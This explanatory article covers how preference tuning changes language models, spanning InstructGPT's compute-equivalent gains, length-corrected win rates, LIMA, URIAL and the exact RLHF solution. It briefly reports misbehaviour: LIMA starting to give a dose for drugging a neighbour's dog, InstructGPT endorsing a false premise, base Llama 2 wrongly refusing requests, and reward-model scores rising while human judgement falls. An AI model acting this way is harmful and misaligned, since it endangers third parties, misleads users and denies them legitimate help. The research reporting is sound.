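A gain of 5 means that tuning improved the score as much as five times the pretraining compute would have. The definition assumes that developers use compute optimally at each scale, for example by choosing the right balance between parameters and training text.

Researchers rarely have untuned models at every scale, so they often estimate only a lower bound on the gain. If a small tuned model beats a large untuned one, the gain is at least the ratio of their pretraining compute. Every size of GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so this ratio equals the ratio of their parameter counts. The small InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3, which has over 130 times as many parameters, so the gain is more than 130-fold.

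Davidson and colleagues give a much higher estimate for InstructGPT: more than 3,900. They get it by combining two comparisons from OpenAI's chart of win rates:

- SFT improved on GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did.
- RLHF improved on SFT by more than a 130-fold increase in model size did.

30 times 130 is 3,900. The second comparison is the most useful here because it concerns preference tuning alone. On this reading, training an SFT model on comparisons between answers improved it more than making it over a hundred times larger.

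The product is less certain than its factors. OpenAI's chart covers only a 130-fold range of sizes, so nobody has seen how people would rate an untuned model with 3,900 times the compute. For the small InstructGPT, that would mean an untuned model with about 29 times the pretraining compute of GPT-3. The product is also right only if each further increase in compute improves ratings as much as the last. Davidson and colleagues suspect that when developers combine several techniques for one task, the total gain is much lower than the product of the separate gains.

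They also call the estimate overly optimistic, because RLHF trains the model directly on predicted human preferences and the evaluation measures human preferences. They find no gain on many academic benchmarks. InstructGPT's researchers limit their claim similarly, writing that alignment was a better investment than larger models "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution".

Davidson and colleagues do find a gain of more than 130 on three public benchmarks, because the small InstructGPT scored higher than the largest GPT-3. But all three are weak evidence. One is TruthfulQA, scored by the automatic method that overstated RLHF's gains. The other two test summarization of news articles and Reddit posts, and InstructGPT's results table lists the same scores for both, to three decimal places, for all twelve models. This is probably a copying error, so the table may contain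 real results for only one of the two.

The summary scores also show how the measure can fail. GPT-3 scored 0.182 with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.197 with 6 billion and 0.196 with 175 billion. The small InstructGPT scored 0.214. This is only modestly better than the largest GPT-3, but GPT-3 did not improve at all between 6 and 175 billion parameters. When more pretraining does not raise a score, even a small gain from tuning looks equivalent to a huge amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues warn about this problem in general terms.

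The same problem probably inflates the figure for preferences. Even the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3, kept generating text after giving the right answer. Pretraining is an inefficient way to fix this, so any method that does fix it will have a high compute-equivalent gain.

OpenAI trained the larger GPT-3 models on no more text than the smaller ones, which further biases the estimate. If it had balanced model size and training text better, the large models would have been stronger and the estimated gain from tuning would have been smaller.

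Most of the other techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined had gains above 5 on at least one benchmark, and many had gains above 20. These included teaching a model to use a calculator and prompting it to reason step by step. InstructGPT's gain is the highest in their survey, and they estimate that its tuning took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining. The direct comparison between the small InstructGPT and the largest GPT-3 supports a gain of over a hundred in how well people like the answers, but not a similar gain in general ability.

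### Length, style and the choice of opponent

A win rate depends on the baseline. GPT-3 often continues a request with more requests instead of answering it, and almost any real answer beats that. Much of the 85% win rate therefore comes from the tuned model answering at all, rather than from the quality of its answers.

Preference tuning can also make a model sound much more like an assistant without making its answers correct. One of OpenAI's test prompts asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 continued with a mock interview about enlightenment and smelly feet. InstructGPT accepted the false premise and gave a measured paragraph with several theories, such as that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, though it noted that there was no hard scientific evidence for them.

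OpenAI's researchers attribute some of this style to having told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. As a result, InstructGPT sometimes replies to a simple question that there is no single answer, even when there clearly is one.

AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has a language model judge a system's answers against those of a fixed baseline. The test was checked against 20,000 human judgements, but a developer can raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, described in *RainbowPO* (2024), that fits a logistic regression for each model to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the model, and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate estimates how often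 the judge would prefer the model's answers if length gave neither side an advantage.

Suppose a model leads the baseline by 1.5 on the regression's scale, which corresponds to a win rate of 82%. If 0.9 of that lead comes from longer answers, correcting for length leaves a lead of 0.6, or a win rate of 65%.

According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raises AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a site where the public votes on pairs of answers. AlpacaEval already ordered models fairly well without the correction. But a rank correlation measures only the order, so a high value doesn't show that the gaps between models are the right size, and those gaps are needed to judge how much tuning improves a model.

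The correction also doesn't adjust for other features of style, such as headings, lists or a confident tone. OpenAI's win rates for InstructGPT have no such correction. OpenAI told its contractors to mark down overly long or rambling answers, which may have limited the effect of length, but the published win rates don't show by how much.

Even a win rate corrected for length poorly predicts other abilities. Ettinger and colleagues tested several models of similar size on length-controlled AlpacaEval and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students.

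| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 69.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.5 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B (distilled) | 26.2 | 56.3 |

Qwen 2.5 has the highest score for chat and the lowest for mathematics. The distilled DeepSeek model solves far more of the competition problems than Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 3, but gets much lower scores from the judge. These models differ in many ways besides preference tuning, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. It does show that chat scores aren't enough to tell how tuning has changed a model's mathematical ability, which has to be tested directly.

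## How well can a pretrained model act as an assistant with little or no tuning?

The few-shot prompt that OpenAI's researchers wrote for GPT-3 produced about half of InstructGPT's gain without changing any weights. One possible reason is that pretraining had already given GPT-3 most of what an assistant needs. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning any tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already continue a request in many formats, such as a list of similar requests or a helpful answer, and on this view tuning only makes it choose the helpful answer.

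### A thousand examples

If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 600 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote 200 more themselves and adapted the last 50 from a collection of academic language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant.

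The training set contained about 750,000 tokens. Training on it for 15 passes took about 0.05 petaflop/s-days by the usual estimate, or 1% of the compute used for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning.

The tuned model, also called LIMA, answered 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared each answer with one from another system and could call a tie. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA matched or beat Anthropic's Claude in 46% of cases, Google's Bard in 58%, and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

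LIMA and DaVinci003 have different base models, so the comparison between them doesn't show that tuning on 1,000 examples can replace RLHF. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is better controlled, because Zhou and colleagues made that model by tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples. Crowd workers preferred LIMA's answers to Alpaca's more often than the reverse.

Further experiments on a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, graded by ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 6, help explain this:

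- **Quality:** 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality and style gave an average about half a point higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Diversity:** The filtered Stack Exchange examples also did better than 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The two sources differ in other ways too, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.
- **Quantity:** Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not improve the answers.

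LIMA's 1,000 tuning examples contained no conversations. In ten test chats, 45% of its replies were excellent, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns. The researchers then added 30 dialogues and tuned the base model again. Excellent replies rose to 76%, and the new model failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach conversation from scratch, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model learned this ability during pretraining.

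LIMA was less reliable with harmful requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to quiet it, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and began to explain the dose. Its training data had only 13 examples of harmful requests.

LIMA shows how few demonstrations can produce a competent assistant. Because its training used only SFT, it doesn't show how much preference tuning, which trains on comparisons between answers, would add. Preference tuning added a lot for InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to those of an SFT model 73% of the time.

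### Where base and tuned models choose different words

If tuning mainly teaches a format, a base model and its tuned version should usually choose the same next token. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

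Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions on average, and second or third at another 14.5%. Lin and colleagues count the remaining 7.8% as shifted. They also report that 5 to 7% of positions shifted in three pairs of base and tuned models with about 7 billion parameters. The tuned model had gone through SFT and RLHF in one pair, Llama 2 and its chat version, and only SFT in the other two. None of the pairs compares an SFT model with the same model after preference tuning, so the separate effect of preference tuning is unknown.

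Many shifted tokens affect the answer's style, such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and the start of "Remember", which often introduces a closing reminder. Words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry", also shift often. Factual words mostly do not shift; in an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length.

The tuned model's predictions differ most from the base model's at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the token the tuned model chooses ranks on average among the base model's top five, and the KL divergence between their predictions keeps falling. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can continue it fluently.

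However, the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's preceding text, so high agreement doesn't mean it would have written the same answer. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens that the base model ranks fourth or lower. An early one can determine the rest of the answer: after "I cannot", even a base model is likely to continue with a refusal. Lin and colleagues treat refusal as part of an assistant's style, but a refusal leaves the user without help.

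A small number of changes can also be hard to find. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to chess. A weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

### Replacing tuning with a prompt

Lin and colleagues next tried to supply the assistant's style through a prompt, URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example questions with answers, 1,011 tokens in all. The answers begin by engaging with the question, list points where this helps, and end with a short summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

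They tested it on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored answers to 800 of them for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored answers to the other 200 for safety. The table gives average scores out of 5.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

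The prompt did better than the developers' own tuning for Mistral and the larger Llama 2. The biggest gain was in safety, where the larger Llama 2 went from 1.50 to 4.96. Lin and colleagues still recommend tuning for uses such as mathematics, coding and interactive agents.

Llama 2 70B with URIAL scored almost as high on this test as the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but GPT-4's 4.79 was near the top of the scale, which left it little room to score higher. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger difference between the two on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores both answers out of 10. Llama 2 70B with URIAL averaged 7.11 and GPT-4 averaged 8.99.

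They compared nine base models using URIAL with their official tuned versions. Five of them show the pattern:

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
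| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Across all nine models, the tuned versions lead by an average of 0.8 points on first answers and 2.0 on follow-ups. URIAL matches tuning only on first answers, and only for Llama 2 70B and the first Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the URIAL score for first answers rose by only 0.10, while the tuned score rose by 1.59. The table cannot show whether Meta's tuning had improved or the new base model had more ability than the prompt could bring out.

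URIAL contains no follow-up questions, which explains part of the gap. Adding three two-turn examples raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for its tuned version. Adding many single-turn examples helped less. First answers stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, and follow-ups got worse.

Zhao and colleagues also searched for the three best examples to add to URIAL. Adding them raised Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score for first answers from 6.95 to 7.81, close to the tuned version's 8.27. But they chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench, and the gains on AlpacaEval were less consistent.

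Some of URIAL's success comes from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, and their code penalised repetition. With the same settings and no examples, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 for first answers. URIAL raised this only to 7.00, while the tuned version scored 8.06. The base model's score varied with these settings, especially with how randomly it chose tokens, but the tuned model's score stayed about the same. Tuning therefore seems to make acceptable answers so probable that random sampling rarely departs from them.

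Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with SFT on the same examples. For Mistral's first answers, the two methods scored about the same with up to 50 examples. SFT then kept improving, and with 4,000 examples it scored nearly as high as the official tuned version. On Llama 3.1 8B, SFT needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompts, which used 20 to 30 examples. SFT did better on follow-up questions with both models, although every training example was a single exchange.

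The gap between prompting and tuning therefore doesn't measure the effect of preference tuning alone. The official models had varying amounts of SFT and preference tuning, and a few thousand demonstrations closed most of the gap for this Mistral model.

### Training on answers alone, or on one task

Hewitt and colleagues, at Stanford University, examined how little information about following instructions training data needs to contain. For each base model, they tuned a reference version on LIMA's 1,030 examples, including the 30 dialogues. They then measured how often other versions of the model beat the reference version on length-controlled AlpacaEval, where a 50% win rate means equal quality.

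| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers without the prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| None, with three hand-written rules | 24.4% | – |

The models in the second row trained only on answers, each after an empty prompt, so this training didn't teach them which answer belongs to which request. Surprisingly, they still answered requests. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the training moved them over 90% of the way from the base model to the reference version.

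The likely explanation is that base models can already match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues gave models a request and compared the probability of the answer written for it with that of an answer to a different request. The base Llama 2 gave the matching answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time. Instruction tuning did not improve this rate, which was 77.4% afterward.

For the moon-landing prompt, a base model may assign a higher probability to an explanation than to a recipe, but the highest to a list of further requests. Training on answers makes answer-like text more probable in general, and the explanation still ranks above the recipe because the model could already match answers with requests.

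Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Just under 10% of LIMA's answers begin by restating the request, but removing these restatements made almost no difference. Their format also labelled the two speakers as user and assistant, which might have given the model a hint. When they changed the labels to A and B, Llama 2's win rate went from 43.3% to 41.8%.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in prompts. Mistral 7B scored almost as well with URIAL's three example answers alone (6.94) as with the complete question-and-answer pairs (6.99). Its score fell to 5.04 when each answer was paired with the wrong question.

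The next five rows of the table are for models that were each trained on one narrow task. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on mathematics problems gave an ordinary explanation. Such models often ended their answers with four hash marks and a number, as the mathematics data does, but otherwise answered normally. The exception was the model trained on chess, which replied to almost everything with a chess game, perhaps because games begin with one of very few moves.

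Finally, Hewitt and colleagues tried three hand-written rules in place of training. The rules give every possible next token a score, which becomes a probability $p_{\text{rules}}$. The adapted model combines it with the base model's own probability:

$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is the next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule steadily raises the probability of ending the answer. Another changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and a third penalises tokens already in the answer. Together they raised Llama 2's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Without the rule about ending, the win rate was 10.4%.

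The rules make a base model respond more like an assistant, but many responses are poor. With a win rate of 24.4%, the adapted model loses about three in four comparisons to a model tuned on about a thousand examples. When asked about the names of the states, it gave general facts about the country.

### Base models that have already seen conversations

All these experiments assume that a base model has not already been trained on instructions and answers. Hewitt and colleagues warn that developers increasingly include such data in pretraining, which would make the team's results less surprising.

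The Allen Institute included instruction data and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's pretraining to prepare the base model for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues describe a second stage of pretraining, called midtraining, that uses 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 1.1 billion of those tokens come from Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data, 5 billion from FLAN's academic tasks, and 8.3 billion from reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem in writing. The Tülu 3 portion alone has about 1.45 million examples, over a thousand times as many as LIMA used.

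The institute compared midtraining with and without this data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including the data raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. The institute left out the special markers that separate speakers in a chat, because a model trained on them kept producing them in its answers. A developer who later prompts the base model with a plain-text conversation is therefore using a format from its training.

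This also affects how to count the compute for tuning. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on these 14.4 billion tokens takes about $2.8\times10^{21}$ operations, all counted as pretraining. An H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so at the 41% utilisation reported for pretraining, the training takes about 1,900 GPU-hours, more than twice the 775 for the final DPO run.

Other base models have been trained on similar data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, lists 17 billion FLAN tokens in the midtraining collection for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model trained on the Olmo 3 midtraining mix.

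The results for OLMo 7B, a model from February 2024, best withstand the objection. Hewitt and colleagues chose it because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data into pretraining. Training on answers alone worked as well on this model as on Llama 2, as did training on most of the narrow tasks. Some conversations may have entered its data by accident. Ordinary web pages also contain many questions with answers, but the superficial alignment hypothesis allows for learning from such pages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), which formally defines the hypothesis, also avoids most of the problem by mainly using Olmo 3 checkpoints from before midtraining.

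The evidence from Llama 2 and Mistral is weaker because the base models may have seen instruction data. Lin and colleagues write that their base models had no tuning on such data, but Hewitt and colleagues found no guarantee of this for Llama 2. Hewitt and colleagues also had to make words such as "I" and "We" less likely because the base Llama 2 used them to wrongly refuse requests, which may be a sign that it had seen an assistant's answers. The token comparisons, URIAL's scores, the three-rule experiment and Mistral's score of 6.61 with no examples all depend on these models. LIMA's base model dates from early 2023, before training base models on instruction data became common, but Zhou and colleagues did not test a second base model known to be free of such data.

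The objection does not weaken the finding that tuned models outperform prompted ones. Any conversations in the newer base models' training data should have helped them respond to URIAL, yet they still scored well below their tuned versions. Without that data, the gap might have been even larger.

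## Why can comparisons between answers change behaviour so much?

Even without tuning, GPT-3 answered OpenAI's code question about half the time. If a good answer already has some chance of appearing, tuning can make it the usual answer without moving the model very far from where it started. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, from which we can work out how far the model has to move.

### The exact solution

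RLHF maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Take one prompt $x$ at a time, and suppose the model can give its answers any probabilities at all. The best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, take the old probability of each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale.

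The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective makes the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi_\theta$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$.

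The equation for the reward also explains why DPO can replace reward scores. Two answers to the same prompt have the same $Z(x)$, which cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. This leaves only the difference in $\beta\,m(y)$, which the DPO loss uses instead.

Tuning multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their rewards, so a small $\beta$ turns a moderate preference into a large change in the odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is 2 higher wins 88% of comparisons, or odds of 7.4 to 1. With $\beta$ at 1, tuning multiplies that answer's odds against the other by 7.4. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor is 7.4 squared, or about 55.

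Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal tuned model writes what the starting model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. If the starting model writes one of two texts with equal probability, and the first has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the second a 30% chance, the ideal tuned model gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%.

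### A worked example

Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer to the moon-landing prompt, with the probabilities and rewards in the table, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Kind of answer | Reward | Probability before | Multiplier | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More requests | 0 | 60% | 1 | 0.600 | 14% |
| Off the subject | 0 | 25% | 1 | 0.250 | 6% |
| Correct but too technical | 1 | 10% | 7.4 | 0.739 | 17% |
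| Clear to a child | 2 | 5% | 54.6 | 2.730 | 63% |

The products add up to 4.32, and dividing each one by this total gives the last column. The clear explanation's share of answers rises from one in twenty to nearly two in three, and the average reward rises from 0.2 to 1.44.

The KL divergence is only 1.41 nats, or about 2 bits, which is the information needed to choose one of four equally likely options. A user would find the model's behaviour completely changed, even though every answer it gives is one it gave before.

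The divergence is measured over the whole answer, however long it is. If the first few words determine what kind of answer follows, all 1.41 nats can fall on those words, and the rest can stay as the starting model would have written it. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared base and tuned models token by token, with predictions differing most at the start of an answer.

### When the good answer is very rare

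Suppose the clear explanation starts with a probability of one in a billion instead of 5%, and the rest of that 5% goes to requests for more explanations. The multiplier is still 54.6, but the clear explanation's final probability is only about 33 in a billion. The technical answer rises from 10% to 45%, and for practical purposes the model still never gives the clear one.

A larger reward could make up for this in the formula, but the clear explanation would need a reward of about 10.6 to reach 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that means people would prefer it to the worst answers in all but about one of 40,000 comparisons. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so human comparisons are unlikely to support such a large reward.

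RLHF would also have to find the answer, because it can only reward what the model writes. InstructGPT's training had 256,000 episodes. Even if all of them had used this one prompt, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion answer would have been about 1 in 3,900. The explanation for preference tuning's large effect therefore depends on good answers having a reasonable probability before tuning starts. (DPO doesn't have the same difficulty in finding answers, since a developer can put answers from any source into its pairs.)

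Training can make some rare answers common in stages. Suppose an answer is rare because it depends on nine independent choices, each with a one-in-ten chance of being right. If the reward rises with each right choice, training can make all nine common, because each already appears in a tenth of the samples. The complete answer then becomes common too. But if the model earns a reward only when all nine are right, it will almost never earn one.

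### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can get a similar effect without changing any weights. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In the worked example, the chance that 16 answers include at least one clear explanation is

$$1-0.95^{16}\approx 56\%$$

which is not far below the 63% from tuning.

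Researchers often calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n from its starting model as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula gives only an upper bound. For 16 answers the bound is 1.84 nats, while the true divergence in the worked example is 1.65. The bound can be much too high when the model often repeats a few answers. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

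Best-of-n also achieves close to the highest average reward possible at its divergence, at least in this example. With 16 answers, its average reward is 1.49. The exact RLHF solution with the same divergence, which needs a slightly smaller $\beta$, averages 1.55.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-n beats a single answer from the starting model in at most $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons, which is 75% for three answers and 94% for sixteen. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's 73% of the time. Someone who always knew which answer the contractors would like best could get close to that rate by picking from three SFT answers, with a divergence of at most 0.43 nats. A 73% win rate therefore doesn't require answers that the SFT model rarely gives, although a reward model picks less well than this person would, and a win rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred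 answers are.

Beirami and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which best-of-n had higher win rates than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same divergence. If those results are right, reinforcement learning is not an especially efficient way to improve answers for a given amount of change. Its practical advantage is that the developer trains the model once, whereas best-of-n has to generate $n$ answers for every request.

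*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned by reinforcement learning, using 398 prompts. A program supplied the reward by checking each image, so this is verifiable-reward RL, not preference tuning. When a perfect selector chose the best image, about eight images from the original model matched one from the tuned model. With 16 images and a selector that developers could use in practice, the original model was still 9.3 percentage points behind. Best-of-16 also uses about 16 times as much compute per prompt, so 1,000 GPU-hours of training would save as much compute as it used after about 134,000 prompts.

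The effect of tuning varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. For most prompts, which didn't specify where objects should be, a single image from the tuned model was correct about as often as a person found a correct one among three from the original model. When prompts did specify positions, a single tuned image was correct for 92% of prompts, while a person found a correct image among eight from the original model for only 52%. The tuned model also solved 20 prompts that the original model failed in all of 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved ten of them, so tuning had made some very rare successes common. For the other ten, the study can't establish whether the original model had any chance of success.

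### The first gains need the least change

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how reward and KL divergence change together during RLHF. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, so increasing the divergence from 0 to 1 nat raises the score about as much as increasing it from 1 to 4, or from 4 to 9.

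The starting model isn't at a maximum of the reward, so a small change in its probabilities usually changes the expected reward in proportion. The divergence from the starting model is at its minimum, zero, when training starts, so it grows with the square of a small change. Doubling a small change therefore doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence.

The worked example roughly follows the square-root relation. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 increases the gain in average reward from 0.48 to 1.24 and the divergence from 0.28 to 1.41 nats. The divergence is then five times as large and the gain 2.6 times as large, compared with 2.2 times under an exact square-root relation. The relation doesn't directly determine how much compute tuning takes, since a training step can move a model by a large or a small amount.

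When Bai and colleagues trained and tested all the models with the same reward models, the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel, so moving a given distance from the starting model raised a small model's score about as much as a large one's. If this increase is greater than the large model's lead before tuning, the small tuned model overtakes the large untuned one. Bai and colleagues explain RLHF's large effective gains in model size this way, such as the 130-fold gain for InstructGPT.

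They also guessed that the square-root line might be an upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a limit of this form:

$$\text{gain in expected reward}\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ describes how widely rewards vary among the starting model's answers. The proof requires very high rewards to be at least as rare as under a bell curve. A better training algorithm can't exceed this limit, but the limit is higher for a starting model whose answers vary more in reward. The limit applies to whatever reward the developer measures. If that reward is a reward model's score, it can keep rising while people's opinion of the answers falls.

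Bai and colleagues noticed that their training curves resembled those of best-of-n sampling, which picks the best of n answers from the starting model. They suggested that the square-root relation might mark the range in which RLHF concentrates on existing behaviours rather than teaching new skills, though they called this distinction "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". They report divergences from the starting model typically below 100 nats, but in practice best-of-n can't get far into that range, since it would need more than a billion samples to reach even 20. RLHF can move much further because each update changes the model that generates the next answers.

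### Pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model

So far the good answers have come from the model itself. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can also learn from answers worse than its own. They took a public set of preference pairs and removed every answer from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, or stronger. They then tuned the larger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on what was left. Before this tuning, the 8B model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on the preferred answers lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

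A simpler experiment by Geng and colleagues helps explain the difference. Answers by Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings. The researchers then tuned the model on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Sections in preferred answer | Sections in rejected answer | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
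| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model down toward three sections. A comparison that favoured three sections over two instead taught it that more sections are better, and it kept adding them until almost every word was a heading. Unlike a demonstration, which gives the model a level to copy, a comparison gives it a direction, which it can follow past both of the answers it saw.

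Next they tried to replace the preference data of Tülu 3, whose developers had used strong models to write the answers and GPT-4o to judge them. They kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but used answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. They always counted the larger model's answer as the better one, without judging either. Training on this data raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0. Writing the answers took about 6% as much computation as it had for the original data.

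The small models were "weak" on average, but not at everything. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the SFT model's 31.2, so some of the improvement may come from a better teacher. A pair of even smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, is a harder test because the larger one averaged 11.4 points less than the SFT model. Training on this pair still added 2.1 points. The biggest gain was on MATH, where the teacher was also ahead, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the SFT model improved from 76.0 to 79.8 with a teacher that scored only 66.2.

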